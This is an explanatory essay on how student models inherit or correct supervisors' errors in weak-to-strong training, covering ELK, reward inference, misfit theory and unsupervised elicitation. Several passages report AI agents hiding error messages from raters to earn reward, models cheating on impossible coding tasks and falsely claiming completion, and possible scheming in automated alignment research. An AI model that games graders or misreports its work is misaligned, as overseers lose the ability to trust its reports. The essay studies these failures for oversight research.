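The reply from prior knowledge succeeds only if the true reading's higher prior probability outweighs its worse fit to the labels. Suppose, in a Bayesian calculation, that each extra bit needed to describe an account halves its prior probability. In the example above, the account that includes the grader's weakness gains 0.14 bits per label over the true reading. If the weakness takes an extra 1,000 bits to describe, the true reading remains more probable for about the first 7,100 labels. If it takes only 100 bits, that falls to about 710 labels. A model that already represents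 length and correctness needs few extra bits to describe a weakness such as "long answers fool this grader".

Gradient descent is not Bayesian inference, so these numbers are only illustrative. Still, they suggest that the model is more likely to learn the true reading when the supervisor's errors are rare or hard to describe, and when developers stop training before those errors have had much influence. Pretraining must also make the truth easier to learn than the supervisor's opinion. It may not, because human text contains both common mistakes and discussions of them, which could make a human simulator easier to learn too.

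Christiano and colleagues looked for ways to favour the direct translator when both reporters fit the labels equally well. One idea is to penalise computation, in the hope that imitating a person's reasoning takes more of it. In their counterexample, a thief first rigs the camera so that nobody could notice a theft. From then on, a reporter needs less computation to predict that people will believe the diamond is safe than to work out whether the thief takes it, so the penalty favours the dishonest answer.

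A later proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary more. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how a human simulator could earn this reward by choosing at random among the situations that would explain the video. If the human simulator was already much simpler and faster than the direct translator, it would remain so after this change. These counterexamples show that a preference for speed or variety is not guaranteed to prevent a human simulator, but they don't show how often real training would produce one.

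### Separating a person's values from their mistakes

In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann asked whether a preference for simple explanations could separate what people want from the mistakes they make. Their paper, *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, explains a person's behaviour by combining a reward function, which describes what the person values, with a planner, which describes how the person turns values into choices. The planner includes any errors. An observer sees only the behaviour, and many combinations produce the same behaviour. The long-answer grader's verdicts, for example, fit all of these:

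- the grader wants to approve correct answers, but length is misleading;
- the grader wants to give exactly these verdicts and never makes a mistake;
- the grader wants to give the opposite verdicts and fails every time;
- the grader wants nothing and follows a fixed rule.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that it doesn't help to choose the simplest explanation, meaning the one with the shortest description in some reasonable programming language. Any full explanation is enough to generate the behaviour, so it cannot be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. The last three explanations consist of that description plus a short, fixed addition, so they are very close to the minimum length. The first also has to specify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes, so it is probably longer.

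Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and that behaviour alone cannot supply them. A pretrained model has more information than one grader's verdicts, including what people say about their own mistakes. Using that information still requires assuming that these accounts are evidence of what people value.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

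Leon Lang and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, a 2024 paper about raters who cannot see everything a system did. In their model, a rater forms beliefs about what the system probably did out of view and uses them to judge it. Even a trainer who knows exactly how the rater forms those beliefs may be unable to work out what the rater values.

Suppose that an AI agent installs software and the rater sees only the log. Let a failure that leaves an error message be worth 0 points. A clean log could mean either that the installation worked or that the agent hid the error messages, and the rater considers these 80% and 20% likely. The ratings show that a clean log is worth 6 points. If S is the value of a success and H the value of a hidden failure, then

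0.8·S + 0.2·H = 6.

One solution is S = 10 and H = −10, which describes a rater who thinks hiding a failure is much worse than admitting it. Another is S = 6 and H = 6, which describes a rater who cares only whether the log is clean. More ratings of clean logs will not distinguish the two.

A trainer who treats the ratings as correct will give every clean log 6 points, as in the second solution. The agent then earns 6 points for hiding a failure and none for revealing it. The rater's estimate of 80% may have been accurate at first, but it becomes less so as the agent learns to hide more failures.

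### Errors in automated alignment research

Some developers hope to have AI agents do much of the research needed to make later AI systems safe. Each generation of agents would help gather evidence on whether the next one is scheming, meaning covertly pursuing its own aims. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that this plan could produce convincing but badly mistaken safety assessments even if none of the agents doing the research is scheming.

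The argument's premise is that alignment research includes many tasks with no clear standard of success, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One such task is deciding how much an honesty test shows about a system's behaviour in situations too dangerous to try out. Agents trained on human approval of such work will learn to make it look right to reviewers. Training removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the remaining errors will be unusually hard to find. Agents may also make mistakes that no human researcher would make, which reviewers are not used to looking for.

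Ten papers might each provide evidence that the next system is safe, but their combined conclusion can still be wrong if they all rely on the same mistaken theory of how models behave. Agents with the same weights and training data are especially likely to share assumptions. For a similar reason, Kohli's nine judges were equivalent to only about two independent votes.

Researchers in most fields eventually discover such errors because later experiments fail. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers may not discover them in time, because an overly optimistic assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

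This argument is about future research, and Bowkis and colleagues do not measure how many errors reviewers miss. They cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing the task in 29% of samples. Somebody caught those errors, so they are little evidence of how many go unnoticed. To estimate that number, the researchers propose having non-experts review agents' work on tasks that only experts can check, then comparing their reviews with experts' verdicts to find what they missed.

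## Which supervisor errors pass to the student in theory

Burns and colleagues found that students often outperform the supervisors that label their training data, so some errors evidently don't carry over. Theorists have since worked out which errors these are, mostly in models simple enough to solve exactly. Across these different models, the student doesn't learn the part of the supervisor's error that it cannot represent or has not yet had time to fit, but it learns the rest.

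### A student that projects its labels

In the simplest case, the supervisor gives each answer x a numerical score g(x). The correct score is f(x), so the supervisor's error is e(x) = g(x) − f(x). A model's risk is its mean squared error against f. Any sum or multiple of functions the student can express is also a function it can express, as with a linear layer trained on top of a network's fixed features. With squared loss and unlimited labels, training finds the expressible function closest to g, called the projection of g.

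Any function splits into a part inside the student's space and a part outside it, and the average product of the two parts is zero. If ‖a‖² stands for the average of a(x)² over all inputs, then

‖e‖² = ‖e_in‖² + ‖e_out‖².

If the student can express the target f exactly, projecting the supervisor's labels f + e onto the set of functions the student can express removes e_out and keeps f + e_in. The student therefore learns f + e_in, and its risk is ‖e_in‖².

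Suppose a supervisor adds 2 points to long answers and takes 2 from short ones. It also adds 1 point to answers written as lists and takes 1 from the rest. Half of all answers are long, half are lists, and the two features are unrelated to each other and to the correct score. The supervisor's risk is therefore 4 + 1 = 5. A student that can express length but not format keeps only the length error and has a risk of 4. One that can express format but not length has a risk of 1. A student that can express both copies the supervisor exactly and has a risk of 5. Giving the student more features therefore does harm when the extra features match the supervisor's errors.

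The same calculation applies to yes-or-no labels if the student is trained with squared loss to predict the chance of approval. The long-answer grader approves 70% of long answers when only 40% are right, and a student that can represent whether an answer is long learns this entire error of 30 percentage points.

If the student cannot express the target exactly, it also loses f_out, the part of the target outside its space, and its risk becomes ‖e_in‖² + ‖f_out‖². *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives an example in which ‖f_out‖² is 2 and the supervisor's risk is again 4 + 1 = 5. The student's risk is 1 + 2 = 3 if the larger component of the supervisor's error lies outside the student's space, but 4 + 2 = 6, higher than the supervisor's, if that component lies inside.

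### Misfit between student and supervisor

The misfit is the mean squared difference between the student's predictions and the supervisor's labels, and a trainer can measure it without knowing any correct answers. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that

student's risk ≤ supervisor's risk − misfit.

For the projecting student above, the misfit is ‖e_out‖² and the two sides of the inequality are equal. The theorem also covers students whose functions form any convex set, which is a set that contains every blend of any two of its members. The student is the point in the set closest to the supervisor's labels, and the target is also in the set, so the angle at the student in the triangle joining supervisor, student and target is at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from supervisor to target is at least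 the sum of the other two squared distances.

This argument assumes squared loss, a convex set that contains the target, and an exact best fit over all possible inputs. A second theorem relaxes the last two conditions but adds error terms. One is proportional to the square root of the lowest risk the student could achieve, so if that risk is 0.01, the term is some multiple of 0.1. Others shrink with the fourth root of the number of labels, so halving these terms takes 16 times as many labels. In the paper's experiments on synthetic and real data, the gain still matched the misfit closely.

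When the supervisor is wrong throughout a region that the student can represent, the student reproduces the error, so it adds nothing to the misfit. If the supervisor makes no other errors, the theorem guarantees only that the student will be no worse than the supervisor. The misfit also doesn't measure how much error remains. Charikar and colleagues suggest choosing the supervisor with the smallest risk minus misfit, but calculating each supervisor's risk requires correct labels.

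*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result from squared loss to classification with the usual log loss when the student's set of possible models is convex. When the set isn't convex, the result for blends of k student models includes an extra error term that goes to zero as k grows.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compares the student's and supervisor's risks averaged over many possible training runs. If a student's predictions match the average predictions of all the supervisors that could have produced it, its expected risk is below the supervisor's by at least the expected misfit. This result requires neither convexity nor a target that the student can express.

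For example, suppose that every training run produces a supervisor with the same 2-point error about length, but that the 1-point error about lists favours lists in half of the runs and penalises them in the other half. Averaging the supervisors cancels the error about lists but not the error about length, which every run shares, so a student that matches the average reduces the risk from 5 to 4. Xu and colleagues also note that computing this average directly is usually impossible, although combining several supervisors may approximate it.

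### Errors with correctly labelled neighbours

A student may also correct a mistake because copying it would force other mistakes. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study classification with a supervisor that always gives the same input the same label and mislabels fewer than half of the cases it labels in each class. Every case has neighbours, such as the paraphrases of a text. Their argument has two main conditions:

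- **Expansion:** any large enough set of wrongly labelled cases has a correspondingly large set of neighbours with correct labels.
- **Robustness:** the student gives most cases the same label as most of their neighbours.

Suppose a grader approves some wrong answers but rejects three paraphrases of each. A student that treats paraphrases alike must give all four versions of an answer the same label. Rejecting all four matches three of the grader's four labels, so training on those labels favours rejection, which is correct.

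Now suppose the grader approves every long wrong answer. Paraphrases of long answers are usually long too, so a wrong answer well inside the set of long answers has no correctly labelled neighbours. A student can approve every long wrong answer and still treat neighbours alike and match every label the grader gave. Expansion fails here, so it no longer gives a reason to expect the student to correct the grader's errors.

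The kind of student also matters. In one of the paper's examples, a rule labels a review positive if it contains "incredible", negative if it contains "horrible", and otherwise leaves it unlabelled. A student that only counts words can learn those two words and match the rule perfectly, without improving on it. A linear classifier using features from SentenceBERT, a pretrained sentence encoder, outperforms the rule and also does reasonably well on reviews that contain neither word.

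Lang and colleagues show that a finite sample is enough to check for expansion, and find evidence of it in real data. But expansion is a relation between correctly and incorrectly labelled cases, so the check requires correct labels for the sample.

### Students that stop early or shrink their predictions

A student that could eventually fit the supervisor's errors may still avoid some of them if training stops before it fits them. In linear models, gradient descent fits each direction (a combination of the student's features) at a speed ψ, which is larger for directions in which the features vary more. After time t, it has fitted a share 1 − e^(−ψt) of whatever the labels contain in a given direction.

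If the student learns two directions at speeds of 1 and 0.01, it has fitted 99% of the first and 5% of the second by time 5. It has then copied nearly all of any error in the first direction, but has learned little of the correct information, or of any error, in the second.

*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) analyzes which errors pass to the student in networks with a random, fixed first layer. The supervisor learns perfectly from correct labels, so its only errors come from having too few neurons. The student is infinitely wide. As the student trains, the error from what it has not yet learned falls, while the error it picks up from the supervisor's particular random features rises. If training never stopped, the student would reproduce the supervisor, so it does best when training stops partway.

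On a scale where always predicting zero has an error of 1, the student's error is at least the square of the supervisor's. If the supervisor's error is 0.1, the student's can be no lower than 0.01. Stopping training at the right time brings the student's error within a constant factor of this limit for certain simple targets, but may not for targets made of several parts, because the parts can require different stopping times. Oliveira and Paquette prove these results for an approximation to the networks, and the approximation closely matched their simulations.

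Early stopping works when the student learns the target faster than the supervisor's errors. If a supervisor overrates long answers, and length is one of the features that vary most among the answers, the student will learn this error early. Stopping before then would also lose any correct information that the student learns more slowly.

A ridge penalty, which discourages large coefficients, has a similar effect. It shrinks the student's predictions, most strongly in directions where its features vary little. This shrinkage filters out some of the supervisor's error but adds bias. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) identifies conditions under which the student has more bias than the supervisor and doesn't improve on it.

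Shrinkage can also make a wrong label more useful than a correct one. In another of Li and Cai's examples, the correct value is 1 and the student's training rule halves each label. The student therefore predicts 0.5 when trained on the correct label, but exactly 1 when the supervisor's label is 2. A trainer would already need to know the size and direction of the supervisor's error to rely on this.

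### Noise, blind spots and the number of labels

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Strong Model?*, separate two kinds of supervisor error in linear regression. The first is noise from the supervisor's limited training sample. The student inherits this noise in full in the directions it has learned and only weakly in the others. The second comes from blind spots, the parts of the target that the supervisor's features cannot represent.

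Suppose real citations should add 2 points to an answer's score and invented ones should subtract 2, but the supervisor cannot tell them apart and so ignores citations when scoring. A student trained on these scores learns to ignore citations too, even if its own features could distinguish real ones from invented ones. This adds 4 to the student's mean squared error, no matter how many scores it is trained on. In the projection picture, this omission is an error inside the student's space.

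Wu and colleagues also prove that a student with enough labels will outperform its supervisor. If training stops at the best point, the performance gap recovered approaches 1 as the supervisor's own training set grows. Both results assume that the supervisor has no blind spots and its only errors are noise, so they don't apply to a supervisor with a systematic error.

A student can filter out noise without having better features than its supervisor. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) gives both models the same p features and the same training rule, without early stopping or a penalty. If the student receives at least p labels from the supervisor, it copies the supervisor exactly. With fewer than p, many functions fit the labels, and the student learns the one with the smallest coefficients, which discards part of what the supervisor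 learned.

With m labels, the average shares that the student keeps in the p directions add up to m, and the student keeps at least as large a share in directions with more variance as in those with less. Whether this lets the student beat the supervisor depends on how the variance is distributed. If every direction has the same variance, the student loses signal and noise in equal proportion and cannot do better. Zeinalpour and Najafi also study variances that follow a power law, where the i-th largest is proportional to i^(−α). When α is between 1 and 2 and p is large, the student beats the supervisor if m is any fixed fraction of p below 1. When α is slightly above 2, the student does so only if m exceeds a critical fraction of p.

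Training on more labels from the same supervisor can therefore turn a student that outperforms the supervisor into a copy of it. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a large study by Busbridge and colleagues that found a similar pattern in language models, where adding teacher-labelled examples eventually removed the student's advantage. Limiting the number of labels does little to counter an error about a prominent feature such as length, because the student retains high-variance directions most.

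### Choosing among several supervisors

Li and Cai show that when several supervisors are available, training the student on the most accurate one can be a poor choice, and so can training on an average weighted towards accuracy. They consider squared loss and students that are linear in their training labels, so training on a blend of two supervisors' labels gives the same blend of the two students those supervisors would have produced separately.

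Suppose two supervisors' errors are uncorrelated, both inside and outside the student's space, and the student can express the target.

| | Supervisor 1 | Supervisor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error inside the student's space | 0.01 | 1 |
| Squared error outside it | 99 | 0.01 |
| Supervisor's risk | 99.01 | 1.01 |

The student filters out nearly all of supervisor 1's error, so its risk is lowest, at about 0.01, when supervisor 1 gets 99% of the weight. The blended labels are most accurate when supervisor 2 gets 99% of the weight, but the student's risk is then 0.98. Li and Cai prove that the ratio between two such risks can be arbitrarily large.

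Averaging a panel's labels can also improve them without improving the student. Let u be an error inside the student's space and v an error outside it, each with a mean square of 1. If one supervisor's error is u + v and another's is u − v, each has a risk of 2. Averaging their labels cancels v and halves the risk to 1, but the student's error is u whether it learns from the first supervisor, the second or the average.

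The supervisors' accuracies and the correlations between their errors don't determine how much error the student inherits. If the student's space and the space outside it both have enough dimensions, the inherited error can be anything from zero to the full risk of the blended labels.

### Two worlds with the same labels

The trainer usually doesn't know those accuracies and correlations either. Li and Cai construct two worlds in which all the unlabelled data and all the supervisors' labels are identical, but the best decisions are opposite. Each case has three unrelated features, u, z and v, and each feature is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The student can express u and z but not v. The two supervisors give the scores

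g₁ = 2u + z + v and g₂ = −2u + z − v.

A student trained on the first learns 2u + z, and one trained on the second learns −2u + z. The target is ½u + v in World C and −½u − v in World D. The gain is the supervisor's risk minus the student's.

| | World C | World D |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of supervisor 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Risk of the student it trains | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| **Gain with supervisor 1** | **−1** | **3** |
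| Risk of supervisor 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Risk of the student it trains | 8.25 | 4.25 |
| **Gain with supervisor 2** | **3** | **−1** |
| Best weights on supervisors 1 and 2 | 5/8 and 3/8 | 3/8 and 5/8 |

A trainer who has to choose one supervisor should choose the first in World C and the second in World D. In both worlds, the worse supervisor produces the larger gain because it leaves more room for improvement, so a large gain is not a reason to prefer a supervisor.

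Equal weights are a reasonable compromise. They give the student a risk of 2.25 in both worlds, which is 0.25 more than the risk of 2 under the best weights for each. No method that uses only these data can keep its expected excess risk below 0.25 in both worlds.

Disagreement between the supervisors doesn't help tell the worlds apart. Subtracting one supervisor's score from another's gives the difference between their errors, so any error they share cancels out. The shared error can still change the best weights. Suppose two supervisors score long answers 2 points apart. If the correct score is halfway between theirs, the trainer should weight them equally. If it equals the lower score, the trainer should give all the weight to the lower scorer.

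Knowing how accurate the supervisors are may not be enough either. In another of the paper's examples, the first supervisor sees only u, the second sees only v, and neither sees z. The target is u + v + 2z in one world and u + v − 2z in the other. Each supervisor reports its best prediction, which is u for the first and v for the second, and has a risk of 5 in both worlds. The student has a single feature, u − v + 2z, so if it learns to put positive weight on u, it also puts positive weight on z. A student trained on the first supervisor has a risk of 4.83 in the first world and 7.5 in the second. These risks are reversed for a student trained on the second supervisor.

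### The missing information

The information that would settle these decisions is small. Let s be the function the student learns from labels g, and let ⟨a, b⟩ be the average of a(x)·b(x) over all inputs. Then

gain = ‖g‖² − ‖s‖² − 2⟨f, g − s⟩.

The trainer can calculate the first two terms from the predictions alone. The last term contains one unknown number, the average product of the target and the part of the labels that the student didn't learn. In the two-world example, that part is g₁ − s₁ = v. Its average product with the target is 1 in World C and −1 in World D, so the gain is 6 − 5 − 2 = −1 in World C and 6 − 5 + 2 = 3 in World D.

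To compare two students, the trainer needs the average product of the target and the difference between their predictions:

risk of student 1 − risk of student 2 = ‖s₁‖² − ‖s₂‖² − 2⟨f, s₁ − s₂⟩.

With m supervisors, at most m such averages determine every gain, and at most m − 1 determine the best weights. Li and Cai describe these averages as projections of the target, and one can estimate them from trusted labels without learning the whole target.

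Assumptions can supply some of this information. If the trainer knows that a projecting student can express the target, the last term in the gain formula is zero and the gain equals the misfit. The trainer may still not know which supervisor is best. If the targets in the two worlds were ½u and −½u, every gain would be the same in both, but the best weights would be 5/8 and 3/8 in one world and 3/8 and 5/8 in the other.

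The trainer may also know exactly how each supervisor learned from the target, for instance by a linear fit to known features. For standard linear methods, the supervisors' predictions then reveal everything about the target except their common blind spot, such as z in the example above. Training can still give a student's predictions a component in that blind spot. Li and Cai call this component leakage. They prove that all the gains are identifiable exactly when no student has leakage, and that the best weights are identifiable exactly when every student has the same leakage.

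Another assumption resembles conditional independence. Suppose at least three supervisors each report the target multiplied by a gain, plus an error, and each supervisor's error is uncorrelated with the predictions of students trained on the other supervisors' labels. The trainer then needs only one more number to choose the weights, although the gains remain unidentified. It isn't enough for the errors to be uncorrelated with the target and with one another.

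A trainer who cannot justify any of these assumptions may still be able to put a range on the gain. Suppose the part of the target outside the student's space has a root mean square of at most ρ. For a projecting student, the identified set for the gain runs from

misfit − 2ρ√misfit to misfit + 2ρ√misfit.

With supervisor 1 in the two-world example, the misfit is 1. If ρ is also 1, the gain is between −1 and 3, and the gains in Worlds C and D are the two ends of that range.

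The formulas require the student to be linear in its labels. They cover linear layers on fixed features, ridge penalties and early stopping from a zero start, as long as the trainer doesn't adjust the settings to suit each set of labels. They cover ordinary fine-tuning of a whole network only when it behaves approximately linearly. But the basic ambiguity affects every kind of student, because the labels alone fit more than one target. Li and Cai's experiments are all synthetic, and they don't show how often accuracy misleads trainers in practice.

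### What disagreement between student and supervisor reveals

It is tempting to treat the cases where a strong student departs from its supervisor as a list of the supervisor's mistakes. For a projecting student, the difference between the supervisor's labels and the student's predictions is

g − s = e_out + f_out.

The misfit includes both the supervisor's errors and any correct information that the student dropped. If the student can express the target, f_out is zero and the student is closer to the truth than the supervisor on average, by exactly the misfit. If the supervisor is perfect, the student is worse by that same amount. With supervisor 1, the misfit is 1 in both World C and World D, although the student is worse than the supervisor in one and better in the other.

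A student can be closer to the truth than its supervisor on average and still be wrong in most of their disagreements, if its mistakes are small and its corrections are large.

When a student agrees with its supervisor, the supervisor's most important errors can go unnoticed. In the earlier example, the supervisor has a 2-point error about length and a 1-point error about lists, and the student can express length but not format. They disagree by 1 point on every answer, and an expert who investigated these disagreements would find the error about lists. The larger error about length would not appear in any disagreement, because the student has learned it.

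## Which supervisor errors students copy in experiments

In theory, a student copies the supervisor errors that it can represent and has time to learn. An appendix to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns et al., 2023) reports the first controlled tests of this.

### Errors that a student can imitate

In the simplest test, the supervisors and the student were linear classifiers that judged answers to science questions. Their inputs were features taken from inside a medium-sized GPT-4-family model. Each supervisor could use only the first 10, 30, 100, 300 or 1,000 features, and the supervisors' accuracy ranged from about 58% to 85%. The student could use every feature, so it could reproduce any supervisor's verdicts exactly.

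Students barely improved on these supervisors. They agreed with their supervisor much more often than the supervisor was right, so they must have copied some of its mistakes.

The researchers then replaced each supervisor's mistakes with the same number of random ones, and the students became much more accurate than their labels. In a third version, they kept the labels of the 300-feature supervisor, which was about 80% accurate, and added random mistakes. Flipping 10% of those labels lowers their accuracy to about 74%. The students got back to roughly 80% but no further. They had averaged out the random mistakes and kept the supervisor's own, as we would expect from the theory of misfit.

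### Six sets of labels with the same accuracy

The second test used whole language models. For each dataset, Burns and colleagues made six sets of labels with the same number of errors, but on different cases.

| Cases with wrong labels | What this tests |
|---|---|
| Those a real weak model got wrong | Natural errors |
| A random selection | Errors with no pattern |
| The longest inputs | A pattern that is easy to learn |
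| The shortest inputs | Another easy pattern |
| Those on which the strong model was least sure | Errors where the student is weakest |
| Those on which the strong model was most confidently right | Errors that contradict what the student could know best |

In the last two rows, "the strong model" means the large model after training on correct labels.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) varied widely between the six sets, so a supervisor's accuracy alone cannot predict what a student will learn. The sets also differed in when the student began to copy the errors. With the weak model's natural errors, the student often learned the task first and the errors later. When the errors fell on the longest inputs, it learned the errors much faster. With random errors, the student often kept improving throughout training.

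The set with errors on the longest inputs resembles the long-answer grader but is more extreme. Every input above a certain length is mislabeled, so a student that predicts the labels perfectly will be wrong on all of them.

Natural errors also reduced students' accuracy somewhat. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy measured against correct labels often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. Stopping training at the peak would have raised PGR by about 15 percentage points on language tasks, but finding the peak requires correct labels.

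### The confidence loss

Burns and colleagues' main experiments used natural errors. On 22 language tasks, plain training on the weak model's labels recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and often more than half with the largest students. When the task was to predict which of two ChatGPT answers people preferred, the same training recovered only about 10%.

To discourage copying, the researchers added a term to the training objective that rewards the student for trusting its own judgement. This confidence loss is equivalent to training the student towards a blend of two labels:

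(1 − a) · (supervisor's probability) + a · (student's own verdict).

The student's own verdict is 1 if its current probability is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The researchers set the threshold so that half of each batch falls above it and half below, because their datasets had about equal numbers of each class. The weight a starts at 0 and rises over the first fifth of training to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

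Suppose the supervisor gives an answer an 80% chance of being right, but the student leans towards rejecting it. Plain training pulls the student towards 0.8. If the label instead blends the supervisor's estimate with the student's own prediction, rounded to 0, and gives the student's prediction a weight of a = 0.75, the label becomes 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.2, so training strengthens the student's disagreement.

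The confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. Students trained with this loss copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. In a handful of cases, they matched the correct answers more often than they matched the supervisor's labels.

The confidence loss contains no information about whether the student or the supervisor is right. It helps if the student's early predictions are more accurate than the labels, but otherwise it can make the student more confident in a mistake. On some datasets it had little effect on accuracy or lowered it, for instance where larger models did worse than smaller ones even after training on correct labels.

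### Why small models may be easier to resist than people

Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did. This is surprising, because a larger model has more capacity to fit the labels, including the wrong ones. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller models when fine-tuning data is limited.

People's mistakes are expected to be easier for a student model to copy, because pretraining on human text teaches a model to predict what people would say.

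To make copying as easy as possible, the researchers added a sentence to every prompt that gave the weak model's verdict and asked the student for its own. Average PGR was 0.002 with plain training and 0.046 with the confidence loss, compared with about 0.2 and 0.8 on the original tasks. The confidence loss still helped noticeably on several tasks, but in most cases the student learned to repeat the stated verdict.

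These were the same kinds of tasks on which students had beaten their supervisors, so the students were able to do better. However, a real student would have to predict its supervisor's verdict and would sometimes be wrong. The result is best read as the limiting case in which the student always predicts correctly.

Burns and colleagues also worried about pretraining on human work, so they tried image models that had learned from pictures without labels. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that was 56.6% accurate. A linear classifier trained on AlexNet's labels, using features from one of the newer models, reached 64.2%. The ceiling was 74.9%, so PGR was about 0.42. With another of the newer models, PGR was 0.58.

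### Dropping the supervisor altogether

If the confidence loss works because the student already knows the answers, a trainer might do without the supervisor. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, propose a method called internal coherence maximization (ICM) that has a pretrained model label the data itself. It searches for a set of labels with two properties:

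- **Mutual predictability:** the model can predict each label from all the others.
- **Logical consistency:** the labels do not contradict each other, for instance by marking two different answers to the same sum as correct.

The score for a set of labels is a constant times the sum of the log probabilities the model gives the labels, minus the number of contradictions. Without the penalty for contradictions, giving every case the same label could score well, because the labels would be very predictable. The search starts from a few random labels, typically eight, and adds or changes one label at a time. It keeps every change that raises the score and, early on, some that lower it.

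The researchers then fine-tuned or prompted the model with these labels. Accuracy came close to what correct labels achieved:

| Task | ICM labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school maths problems | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Checking answers about common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% |

On a fourth task, choosing the more helpful and harmless of two replies, ICM reached 68.0% and training on human annotators' labels reached 65.5%.

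The blog task is a rare case where human supervisors make natural errors on something a model does much better. Five annotators labeled only 54% of the training examples correctly. Prompting the model with their labels drew out much less of its ability than ICM did.

To show where ICM fails, Wen and colleagues imagined someone who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. They gave the model pairs of poems, only one of which used the word "sun", and asked it simply which was better. ICM did no better than guessing. The model had learned a concept of a good poem, but nothing in the poems showed what this person liked. Even a poor supervisor would have given some information about that preference.

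### When truth is not the most noticeable feature

Labels can be predictable and consistent without tracking the truth, as they would be if they sorted political statements by party. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when a feature like party is more salient to the model than truth, meaning more prominent in its internal representation.

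The researchers compared two families of methods. Unsupervised methods, which include ICM, use no correct labels. Easy-to-hard methods use correct labels on an easy task, such as saying which of two numbers is larger, and rely on what the model learns carrying over to a harder one. Most of the methods tested were linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. Instead of ICM, the researchers used a prompting method that needs less compute and repeatedly relabels examples using its own previous labels.

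In the first test, each maths problem came with one right and one wrong solution. The researchers picked one of the two at random and added a distracting feature to it:

- When the prompt described a character who agreed with the chosen solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points.
- When the chosen solution had extra punctuation, most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy.
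- When it was in a different tense, most stayed within 2 points.

The most harmful of these features was someone's opinion. A supervisor's opinion may be just as prominent to a student trained on human text.

The second test used statements from a fact-checking website, each labeled for truth and for political leaning. The two labels were unrelated. When the prompt was about political leaning, every method's answers mostly tracked it. When the prompt was about truth, every method still tracked political leaning more closely than truth, except for a set of methods that combined many probes. In a similar test with online comments, nearly all the methods tracked toxicity at least as closely as sexual explicitness, even when the prompt was about sexual explicitness.

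A method's confidence was also a poor guide to what the model knew. The researchers mixed maths solutions with political opinions, which have no correct answer. A good method would be confident about the maths and unsure about the opinions, but every unsupervised or easy-to-hard method was roughly equally confident in both.

Canavan and colleagues did not test fine-tuning or weak-to-strong methods, so the confidence loss might do better. But it similarly relies on the student's leanings, and its threshold assumes balanced classes. Imbalance hurt other methods. When at least 99% of the computer commands in a training set were safe, no method that learned from that set separated safe commands from malicious ones with an AUC above 0.75.

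### Errors on cases the student already gets wrong

A wrong label may affect a student differently depending on whether the student would have answered correctly without it. In *SIMIT*, Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos (2026) measured how often errors in the labels coincide with the student's own errors. In their experiments, a model that answers questions about images tries to improve itself on test questions, with no weaker supervisor and without seeing the correct answers.

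Four existing methods train the model on its own answers, rewarding answers that most of its attempts reach or that it judges to be good. With SIMIT, the model creates practice questions similar to the original. It chooses each answer first and then makes an image to match, so it doesn't need to solve the original question.

The researchers compared the share of wrong labels on questions that the model originally got wrong with the share on questions that it got right:

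δ = P(label wrong | model wrong) − P(label wrong | model right).

If label errors are unrelated to the model's own errors, δ is zero. For the four existing methods, a label is an answer that training encouraged. For SIMIT, it is the answer to a practice question made for that test question. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged whether each label was correct without knowing which method had produced it. The last column gives the average relative improvement across 17 benchmarks.

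| Method | Labels wrong when model was wrong | Labels wrong when model was right | δ (points) | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRLM | 54.5% | 32.3% | +22.3 | 0.9% |
| TTRL | 61.5% | 21.7% | +39.9 | 0.6% |
| EMPO | 69.2% | 25.4% | +43.8 | 1.8% |
| TTRV | 85.0% | 5.9% | +79.1 | 2.1% |
| SIMIT | 6.3% | 12.8% | −6.5 | 7.2% |

Kaya and colleagues argue that supervisor errors do more harm where a model already fails, because they reinforce those failures. On one benchmark, the model often called answerable questions unanswerable. TTRL rewards the majority answer, which was "unanswerable" in 99.2% of its training steps there, so it mostly rewarded the mistake.

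But the table doesn't isolate the effect of where errors fall. Only 12% of SIMIT's labels were wrong overall, compared with 33% to 38% for the others, and that alone could explain its lead. Among the four existing methods, the one with the highest δ improved the model most.

A result from Wen, Ankner and colleagues also complicates the argument. The model did substantially better with ICM's labels than with equally accurate labels whose errors were random. ICM's errors probably fall on cases the model itself misunderstands, so this looks like the reverse of what Kaya and colleagues describe.

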